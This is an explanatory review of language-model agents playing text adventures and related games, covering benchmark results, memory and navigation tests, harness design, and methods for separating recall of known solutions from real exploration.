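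| Steps the player needs | Games finished within 500 steps | Games finished within 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the walkthrough | 17 | 18 |
| Twice as many | 4 | 15 |
| Three times as many | 0 | 6 |

A newcomer who explores at all will need far more steps than the walkthrough, so most of these games are very hard to finish on a first attempt within the 500-step limit. The limit does not explain why GPT-5 reached checkpoints more slowly after step 500, because a player who was merely slow would have kept about the same pace.

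The agents may have got stuck because they ran out of ideas or of light for the lamp and did not go back far enough. Alternatively, the test conditions may have made them stall. By the end of a run, the model has to search a record that can exceed 100,000 tokens, without a notebook or map. It might keep making progress if it had a shorter record or better notes.

The measure also gives no credit for progress between checkpoints, so 300 steps of careful mapping would score the same as 300 steps of walking in circles. An average gain of 3.4 points across 25 games is 85 points in total, which could come from almost completing one game or from small advances in many.

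The runs with hints provide some evidence that not knowing the solutions is not the whole reason for the stall. GPT-5's pace in those runs still fell from 14 points per 100 steps to 1.6, though part of the drop is due to the five games it had already finished. A more direct test would continue from the position at step 500 twice, once with a fresh summary in place of the full record and once with a hint for the current puzzle. If the summary alone restored progress, the long record was probably the obstacle.

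The slow progress after 500 steps was observed in models from 2025, and newer models may differ. In TALES, GPT-6 Astra was still gaining points quickly between steps 100 and 500, so a step limit that barely lowered GPT-5's score may stop a newer model while it is still advancing.

### Model size and length of reasoning

Phan and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same company under identical test conditions. Each cell below gives the larger model's progress first.

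| Larger and smaller model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 37.8%, 15.9% | 70.0%, 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 22.8%, 10.6% | 37.5%, 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2%, 14.4% | 60.6%, 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.4%, 24.7% | 60.5%, 57.2% |
| Grok 3, Grok 3 mini | 18.9%, 22.4% | 41.9%, 32.2% |

In all five pairs, the larger model did better relative to the smaller one with hints than without. Perhaps larger models are better at finding the relevant line in a long booklet and applying it. But the models in a pair differ in more than size. The companies do not publish the sizes of most of these models, and "mini" is a product name that can also reflect different training. Grok 3 mini reasoned at length before answering, while the larger Grok 3 apparently did not, which may be why the smaller model led without hints.

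The evidence on reasoning length is weaker still, because it comes from comparing different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 216 tokens per step and GPT-4.1 about 56. Gemini's progress was only 0.4 points higher without hints, but 23 points higher with them. Long reasoning may help more when a model has useful information to reason about, but Gemini may also be better at reading long documents.

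Phan and colleagues did not control how much step-by-step reasoning the models did. They ran every reasoning model at high effort and let the Claude 4 models think for up to 20,000 tokens, but the longest outputs they list for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are 1,700 and 1,900 tokens. The models determined how much they wrote, and the limit made little difference. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to run one model at several levels of effort.

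### Remembering the playthrough

Some failures in the TextQuests transcripts, such as the misremembered matchbook in *Zork I* and the climb down the cliff in *Wishbringer*, were not caused by hard puzzles. The matchbook error was a failure of memory, an ability that *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests separately.

In the text part of EMemBench, an agent plays one of 15 Jericho games for up to 200 steps. A program then writes about 80 questions on that playthrough and works out the correct answers from the game's log and internal state. The same agent then answers the questions. In the simplest setup, the model reads the last ten turns while it plays and the full log when it answers.

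Li and colleagues also had 11 people play the games and answer questions about their own playthroughs. From memory alone, they got 23.2 percent right, since few people remember what they did at a particular step. The table compares GPT-5.1 reading its own log with people who could consult theirs.

| Type of question | GPT-5.1 with its log | People with their log |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the action at a given step | 76.7% | 80.6% |
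| Several linked facts | 35.7% | 59.4% |
| Patterns and counts over the whole playthrough | 30.7% | 53.9% |
| Places and directions | 34.5% | 54.9% |
| The order of events | 54.1% | 76.0% |
| Logical inferences, such as when an object was first in the inventory | 57.6% | 47.4% |
| Things that never happened | 46.9% | 74.3% |
| All questions | 49.7% | 65.6% |

The comparison is approximate because every player had a different playthrough and therefore different questions. People also had only 60 seconds per question, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, GPT-5.1 was far behind on questions that required combining several parts of the log. One agent had visited 25 places but counted only 18, because it left some out and merged others. An agent that makes this mistake during play may treat an unexplored area as explored.

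GPT-5.1 did much better on single facts, but still got almost a quarter of them wrong even though the answers were in its input. Agents in a 500-step run need such facts constantly, so occasional errors like the one with the matchbook are to be expected.

Li and colleagues then gave the models external memory tools, which store notes during play and retrieve some of them later. The best tool, A-MEM, links related notes to each other. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8 to 51.4 percent and that of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, from 44.9 to 51.9 percent. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose only from 49.7 to 49.9 percent, far less than the variation between random seeds. Another tool, Mem0, lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy to 36.3 percent. With Mem0, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 92.1 percent of the questions about things that never happened but only 8.7 percent of those about linked facts, as one would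 expect from an agent that often answers "not answerable".

These results could depend on how each agent had played, so Li and colleagues ran a second test in which every method answered questions about the same playthroughs, one of each game by GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 with the log alone did better on these shared playthroughs than on its own, while the agents with LangMem (a third tool) and A-MEM did better on their own playthroughs. A test of memory on prepared documents may therefore rank memory tools differently from a test on an agent's own experience.

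Accuracy on these questions does not measure how well an agent explores, because an agent can remember a short walk perfectly without ever leaving the starting area. On Zork I, GPT-5.1 scored 30 of 350 points, visited 11 of the game's 107 places and answered 42 percent of the questions correctly. Across the games, Li and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent link between the share of places an agent visited and its accuracy.

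### Finding the way

At the cliff in *Wishbringer*, a player must reverse a route they have already taken. *MANGO* tested this ability in 2024 on maps of 53 Jericho games. The model reads the start of a walkthrough, such as the first 70 steps of Zork I, and then answers questions. For a destination question, it must say where a list of moves leads from a given starting point. For a route question, it must say how to get from one place to another.

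In the Zork I walkthrough, the player goes down from the Dome Room to the Torch Room, then south twice to the Altar. A route question asks how to get from the Altar back to the Dome Room, and the answer is north, north, up. Ding and colleagues call such a question hard because the player never makes those moves in the walkthrough. They played the games to check that each reversed move worked.

Ding and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table shows results for the two best models, on questions that both answered, and for people.

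| Question | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, moves in the walkthrough | 81% | 83% | 100% |
| Destination, some moves not in the walkthrough | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Route, moves in the walkthrough | 47% | 55% | 77% |
| Route, some moves not in the walkthrough | 19% | 46% | 91% |

The human participants were students among the paper's authors, and they answered only 61 questions in total. They took notes and spent an average of 15 minutes on a destination question and 30 on a route question. Their results are therefore evidence that careful people can answer the questions, but not much evidence of how well a casual player navigates. The models often invented places or connections, and one such error usually made the rest of the route wrong. Larger maps and similar place names also made the questions harder for GPT-4.

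To test whether navigation matters for play, Ding and colleagues took 284 points in the walkthroughs where the best next command was a move, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose from a list of valid actions. Both models chose significantly better when the prompt also described which nearby places each direction led to. They could have worked this out from the record they had already read, so they did worse without it because they did not build or use a map. But the prompt also named destinations, which may have led the models to favor moving over picking up objects.

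GPT-4's results from 2024 may not hold for current models. The reversed-route question still helps diagnose a low score, because a model that fails it will waste steps in any game with a large map.

### What the harness keeps

All these results depend on what the harness gives the model to read. TextQuests supplies the full record, but a harness can instead keep only recent steps, retrieve selected older ones or replace the record with notes.

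*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by running each one with GPT-5 on the same six text games, which a language model had generated for the test. Each run lasted up to 500 steps.

| What GPT-5 read at each step | Average share of the main quest completed | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.7% | 51,600 |
| Recent steps and older ones retrieved from a database | 30.0% | 2,500–3,400 |
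| Recent steps only | 24.1% | 2,500–3,400 |

(The token figures leave out one of the six games.)

GPT-5 did best with the full history in all six games, but this required at least 15 times as many tokens. With a fixed token budget, an agent that reads less could play for many more steps, and this comparison does not show which would get further. Most of the results come from one run per game, but the lead in all six games is still good evidence that GPT-5 used information from far back in the record.

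Agents with the full history still made careless mistakes, such as trying to enter forbidden areas during fights after reading the same error message several times. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding written reflections or summaries did not help the reasoning models. They suspect these models already do something similar before answering.

Shorter records can work as well as full ones where the useful facts are predictable. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a small record that an ordinary program updates after every step:

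*s*ₜ = φ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The program φ takes the previous record, the new text and the last action, and produces the new record. A language model proposed many versions of this program, and a search kept those that used less text while preserving the agent's success. The records cut the model's input by up to 71 percent on ALFWorld's household chores and up to 57 percent on ScienceWorld's experiments. Success was 1.7 points higher than with the full history, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so any loss was probably small.

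A program for household chores can learn from practice to record which cupboards the agent has opened. Games such as *Anchorhead* and Infocom's *Enchanter* are harder because the important detail may be a name on a page that the player read 200 steps earlier, which a program would probably have discarded.

*Memorilla* (2026) also reports that performance depended on training. It adds a memory component to Qwen3-4B, a small frozen model, which still reads the text of the game so far. On TextWorld games, the average success rate over three attempts was 18.6 percent with the game history alone, 15.3 percent with an untrained memory and 24.2 percent with a trained one. The trained memory also helped the agent break out of loops between rooms it had already explored. Most of the remaining failures were in the longest games, where the solution approached or exceeded the 50-turn limit.

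Some harnesses for Jericho games combine several aids. The one in *Learning to Play Like Humans* (Zhang and Long, 2025) draws a map as the agent plays, keeps a list of verbs and objects that have worked, and writes a short lesson whenever the score changes. The list contains only commands the agent has discovered, so it reveals less than Jericho's list of valid actions. Zhang and Long tested the harness on nine games, with ten attempts of 250 steps each, and report that it improves the models' play. Its lessons carry over from one attempt to the next, so its scores are not comparable with those of a model on its first attempt.

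The instructions in a harness can also restrict exploration. The prompt in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (JitRL, 2026) contains a summary of the game, notes from past play, the most recent steps and an instruction to explore every new location thoroughly before leaving. When the prompt includes a list of actions, it also states that any other command is invalid and will fail. If the list comes from Jericho, that is untrue, and a model that used only the listed actions could not read the leaflet in Zork I.

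*Letting Claude Play Text Adventures*, a programmer's post on borretti.me, gives a sense of how much a harness can change one model's play. The programmer connects Claude to *Anchorhead* through dumb Frotz, using two harnesses. The first keeps the whole session in the model's input. The second shows only the last five turns and notes that Claude can add to or delete from.

| | Full history | Last five turns and notes |
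|---|---|---|
| Getting the keys to the house | about 10 turns | about 250 turns |
| Finding the house | about 100 turns | not before the turn limit |
| Reaching the second day | 150 to 200 turns | not before the turn limit |
| Size of each request | over 40,000 tokens by turn 350 | 10,000 tokens by turn 500 |

With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved the first puzzle easily, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly wandered around the map. The programmer had expected the long history to confuse the models, but cost became a problem first. At the growth rate in the table, 350 turns with the full history would use roughly 7 million input tokens. With notes, Claude spent about 40 turns on the garbage cans by the estate agent's office before it got into the office, then circled the town and collected redundant notes.

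These are one person's informal trials, without a count of runs or a fixed scoring rule, so the turn counts are only a rough guide. They agree with the AgentOdyssey result that a strong model makes much less progress when it sees only a short window of recent steps. They don't show that notes are useless, because the second harness also removed most of the history. A fairer test of notes would add them to the full record, or give both agents the same number of tokens.

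The programmer also had Claude write a small heist game and play it with the same kind of short window and notes. Claude kept trying to climb down a garden well on a rope, although the well had nothing to do with the solution. It stopped only when it noticed that about 20 of its latest notes were about the well. It then solved the final puzzle but reached the turn limit two turns before it could win.

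## Whether models already know the games, and tests on unfamiliar ones

Language models learn from web text, so a model may know a lot about a game before playing it. *Anchorhead*, Zork I and most of the other games in Jericho are decades old, and players have put walkthroughs, maps and transcripts of them on the web. Infocom's hint booklets and the source code of the Zork games are online too. The heist game had no walkthrough when Claude played it, because Claude had just written the game.

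A model can easily recognise the game it is playing. Phan and colleagues' TextQuests prompt includes the game's title. Leaving it out would change little, because Zork I prints its own title and then describes a white house with a boarded front door.

### Solutions, maps and conventions

A model may already know a game's solution, its map, or only the conventions of the genre. Any of this knowledge can raise its score without any exploration of the game.

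| What the model knows | Example in Zork I | What the agent can skip |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | The name of Ulysses scares off the cyclops | Working out the connection with the legend |
| The map | The route through the maze | Testing exits and marking rooms |
| The conventions | Carry a light, pick up whatever is loose, read everything | Learning these habits by dying or getting stuck |

Knowing part of a solution can help a lot. Someone who has read how to open the jewelled egg safely avoids a mistake that a newcomer might need a whole playthrough to discover.

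Knowing the map helps most when steps are limited, because the agent takes fewer wrong turns than a newcomer and has more steps left for puzzles. It also knows that there is something behind the troll or under the rug, which a newcomer has to guess.

Conventions are different because they also work in games the model has never encountered. Experienced human players use them too, so it would be odd to call that cheating. They matter mainly in comparisons with people, because a model that has read thousands of transcripts should do better than a person who has never used a parser, even if both are equally good at exploring.

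### Evidence that models remember the games

The simplest way to check whether a model already knows a game is to ask it, as the 2023 researchers did when ChatGPT played Zork I. ChatGPT partly recalled the game, and GPT-6 Astra remarked that it knew the classic walkthrough, but both cases concern the most famous game in the genre. Such answers show that some recall happens, but they don't measure how many points it adds to a model's score.

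Reciting a walkthrough is also a different skill from using one. A model might recite the route but lose its place while playing, or fail to recite it but still type the right command when it reads the room's description. A better check would be to ask the model about every game in a benchmark, in a separate session, and compare its answers with the real walkthroughs. If it scored much higher on the games it recited accurately than on others of similar length, that would be evidence that recall was raising its scores.

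The main evidence that models don't already know the games is that none finished a TextQuests game without hints in 2025, although the solutions were online. Recall was therefore not enough to win, but the models may still have remembered much of the solutions. If a model recalls each command correctly with a probability of 99 percent and cannot recover from an error, its chance of completing a 400-step solution is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. For the 22 steps of *9:05*, it is 80 percent. Random events in *Zork I* make finishing even less likely.

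The runs with hint booklets are better evidence. GPT-5 gained 32 points of progress when it could read the booklets, so it can't have been able to recall most of their contents. Some of the 37.8 percent it reached without them may still have come from memory, especially in the well-known openings.

The argument from failure no longer applies to GPT-6 Astra, which earns the maximum score in many of the Jericho games. It can also recover when a remembered route goes wrong, so even a rough memory of the solution is useful.

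### Achievements within a turn limit

Comparing famous games with obscure ones would be another way to look for recall. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, an August 2025 blog post from Entropic Thoughts, covers both kinds. Of its seven games, *Plundered Hearts* is an Infocom title and the rest are by later, independent authors.

The blogger wrote a list of achievements for the opening of each game and tied each one to a phrase the game prints. In *9:05*, for example, the player earns an achievement when the game prints "Unlocked." at the car, and others for answering the phone, showering and putting on clean clothes. The model isn't told about the list. It plays for a limited number of turns, 40 in *9:05*, while a script counts the achievements. Mistyped commands and examining things also use up turns.

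The percentage of achievements an agent collects measures progress more finely than the game's own score, since *9:05* gives its only reward at the end. These percentages can't be compared between games, though, because each game's list of achievements is handmade. Some games also branch early, so no player could collect every achievement in one attempt.

Seventeen models played four of the games, and five of those models played the other three, mostly once each. The blogger then had Gemini 2.5 Flash play every game six more times to measure the effect of luck.

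| Game | Range over different models, one run each | Range over six runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 13–86% (17 models) | 53–86% |
| *Lockout* | 15–30% (17 models) | 23–46% |
| *Dreamhold* | 0–60% (17 models) | 26–53% |
| *Lost Pig* | 20–53% (17 models) | 40–46% |
| *For a Change* | 11–44% (5 models) | 0–16% |
| *Plundered Hearts* | 19–33% (5 models) | 19–28% |
| *So Far* | 0–28% (5 models) | 0–71% |

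On *9:05*, 12 of the 17 models scored between 53 and 86 percent, a range that one model covered by chance alone. On *Lockout* and *So Far*, one model's repeated runs varied more than single runs across all the models. The ranking of the better models is therefore mostly noise. The test does separate them from the weakest models, such as GPT-4o mini, which scored 13 percent on *9:05*.

The blogger had also tuned the prompt on Claude 4 Sonnet playing *9:05*. After adjustment for game difficulty, Claude 4 Sonnet led GPT-5 Chat by 9 points on the first four games but by only 2 across all seven. Entropic Thoughts gives the tuning as the likely reason and acknowledges other limits of the test.

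Readers raised further problems in the Hacker News thread of the same name, *Evaluating LLMs playing text adventures*. One noted that no people had taken the test. Another pointed out that "GPT-5 Chat" routed requests to various models, and the blogger confirmed that it was not the full GPT-5. A third explained that a player who takes *9:05* at face value reaches its bad ending, and that the good ending requires outside knowledge. The achievements follow the face-value route, so a model that acted on its memory of the twist might score lower.

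The test can't show whether models do better on famous games. No model scored above 33 percent on *Plundered Hearts*, even though a hint booklet for the game has existed since the 1980s. The models may not have remembered the game, or its achievements may have been hard to reach within the turn limit.

### A ten-room game written in 2026

A new game avoids the problem of public solutions. In April 2026 the blogger Derek James wrote a small text adventure as a private benchmark. It has ten rooms, eight portable objects and eleven fixed ones. The player has to find three keys to open the last door.

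The central puzzle is a rotating room with only two openings. The player turns it with a crank in another room, after finding and fitting the crank's handle. A diagram beside the crank marks north, south, east and west in green or red. When south is green, one opening faces the doorway of the room to the south, and the player can enter from there. The player therefore has to change something in one place, then walk elsewhere to check what is different.

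By June, James had tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8, and they all struggled with this puzzle. James reports in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that some treated the diagram as the thing they had to change, while others treated the crank as opening exits in its own room. Even those that connected the crank with the rotating room usually acted as if a green south would open a door leading south from where they stood. Some agents got through by luck.

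James's harness gave the agent a map it could update, an inventory and a list of hypotheses. Before each action, the agent had to predict which action it would learn the most from. Asking the model to view the scene from outside, as a narrator would, didn't help much either.

The results improved quickly over the summer.

| Model | Runs described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | Number not given | Failed to understand the rotating room reliably |
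| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (July) | 1 | Understood it but didn't record the cause in its notes |
| Claude Fable 5 (by August) | 3 | Understood it in 2 runs, never finished the game |
| Claude Opus 5 (August) | 1 | Finished the game in 76 turns |

The deciding factor in the July comparison was the causal map, in which the agent records what affects what. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that a closed doorway had opened and correctly inferred that the crank was responsible, but didn't record the link on its map. It would have needed that link later, because the player has to turn the crank several times. Claude Fable 5 recorded the link. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*, James calls this single run a "very thin, provisional result" and says more runs were too expensive.

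Claude Opus 5 solved the rotating room by testing two wrong ideas. It first thought that the crank moved the arches of the entrance hall, but when it went to look, nothing had changed. It then thought that the crank opened the gold lock between two other rooms, so it turned the crank again and went to check, planning to look at the hall's north arch on the way. The lock hadn't changed, but on the way back the agent found the north passage open and corrected its map. It also tried three wrong ideas with the magnifying glass, which focuses light on a panel to release the silver key, and wasted seven turns.

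The agent used 28 more turns than the 48 a perfect player needs. It probably wasn't recalling the solution, since an agent that knew the answer would be unlikely to inspect the wrong door. James also checked that no part of the harness had leaked hints to another part. A small doubt remains because James had described the crank puzzle in public posts since April, and a model trained on later web pages could have read about it.

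A larger doubt is that the harness was fitted to this one game, even though the game was new to the model. James spent four months revising the harness while watching agents fail at the game, and changed it again the night before the success. A causal map suits a puzzle where a crank acts at a distance, but it might help less in a game about conversation. Running the older models again with the final harness would show how much of the improvement came from the model. Jordan (2025) avoids this problem in AdventureGame, a test that gives models minimal guidance and no planning aids.

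One success, such as James's August result, is good evidence that a model can do something but weak evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent with a 5 percent win rate could still win its only attempt. Failures in small samples are just as hard to interpret, because an agent that succeeds 63 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of failing three times in a row. James also judged from the transcripts whether the agents had understood the puzzle, and a second reader might have judged some of them differently.

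### ARC-AGI-3 and NetHack

Two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which is not a text adventure, help to separate knowledge from exploration. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The model scored 99.9 percent on games that ARC Prize keeps private. In a run at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The harness mattered a great deal here too. In the 99.9 percent run, the harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With only the notes the model chose to keep, its best score was 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, the model that finished James's game, so success in one unfamiliar world doesn't guarantee success in another.

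NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new map every time and ends for good when the character dies, so nobody can follow a walkthrough step by step, but its rules are public. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. The model played open book, with access to the game's source code. It also wrote its own harness, whereas Kenny's hand-built one had failed with earlier models in January.

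Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, say the wins by bots and AI agents so far were narrow and depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. GPT-6 Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, a common choice for beginners. Ryan, Khan and Wilson have an interest in the comparison because their company, Antithesis, sells a rival system that searches through many possible continuations of a game. They also note that serious human players commonly read the source code, which makes access to it less of an unfair advantage than it sounds.

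The NetHack win shows that the model can apply known rules over a very long game in a place it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can discover unknown rules, though in short games where the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself warns against reading too much into the score. A first playthrough of an unfamiliar *Enchanter* would require both abilities at once, and the model would also have to use a clue it read hundreds of steps earlier.

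### Designs that separate recall from exploration

The easiest way to test models on unfamiliar games is to use TextWorld, which can generate a new game, with no existing walkthrough, for every run. The researcher chooses the number of rooms and objects and the length of the solution, and the program builds a map and a chain of actions that solves the game. But the puzzles use a small set of rules about doors, keys, containers and food. The best models already score about 97 percent on the synthetic tasks in TALES, which include TextWorld games, so these tasks no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Having a language model write the worlds can make them harder. In the games generated this way for AgentOdyssey, GPT-5 completed less than half of the main quest on average.

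Altering a classic game would keep its difficulty. The open licence on the three Zork games lets researchers change the source code and share the altered games, and each room's definition lists its exits, so they are easy to edit. A study could compare several versions.

| Version of Zork I | What the researcher changes | What a model can still use from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Solution, map and conventions |
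| New names | Names of places, objects and characters | Conventions, and the rest if it recognises the game |
| New map | Exits and the positions of objects | Puzzle solutions and conventions |
| New solutions | What each puzzle requires | Map and conventions |

A lower score on an altered version could mean that the model had relied on memory, but it could also mean that the new version is harder. People who have never played Zork can provide the control. If *M* is the model's score and *H* the average score of these newcomers, the part due to recall is roughly

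(*M*(original) − *M*(altered)) − (*H*(original) − *H*(altered))

Suppose the model's score falls from 200 points to 90 and the newcomers' score falls from 40 to 30. The estimate is then 110 − 10 = 100 points, but it is rough, because a change that lowers a newcomer's score by 10 points may lower a stronger player's by more. A person would also have to play each altered game to the end to check that it can still be won, since moving one object can make it unwinnable.

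The version with new solutions would also test whether an agent looks for clues when a remembered answer fails. If the cyclops now feared a different name, for example, an agent relying on memory would say "Ulysses" and nothing would happen. It could then look for clues or keep repeating "Ulysses".

Newly published games are another source. The Interactive Fiction Competition produces dozens every autumn, and a model whose training data ends before the release date can't have read their solutions. Researchers have to use these games quickly, before reviews and walkthroughs appear and newer models train on them. OpenAI did something similar in computer security because it worried that models had already seen the software flaws in an older test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on that test and 39 percent on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have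 been harder, so recall may not explain the whole gap.

All of these designs need human scores under the same step limit. A walkthrough shows what a player who knows everything can earn in 100 or 500 steps, but nobody knows what a good first-time player would earn. The Entropic Thoughts blogger would not be surprised to get zero on the 2025 test. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which leaves out people who gave up.

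A similar study of text adventures would cost more because the games are long. ARC Prize paid $115 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, one player who spent 30 hours finishing an Infocom game would cost $2,300, and ten players for each of the 25 TextQuests games would cost $575,000. If each run were limited to 500 steps at 30 seconds per step, it would take a little over four hours and cost about $320, and all 250 runs would cost about $80,000. The researchers would also have to ask the players whether they already knew the game, since many people who volunteer to play Zork will have played it.
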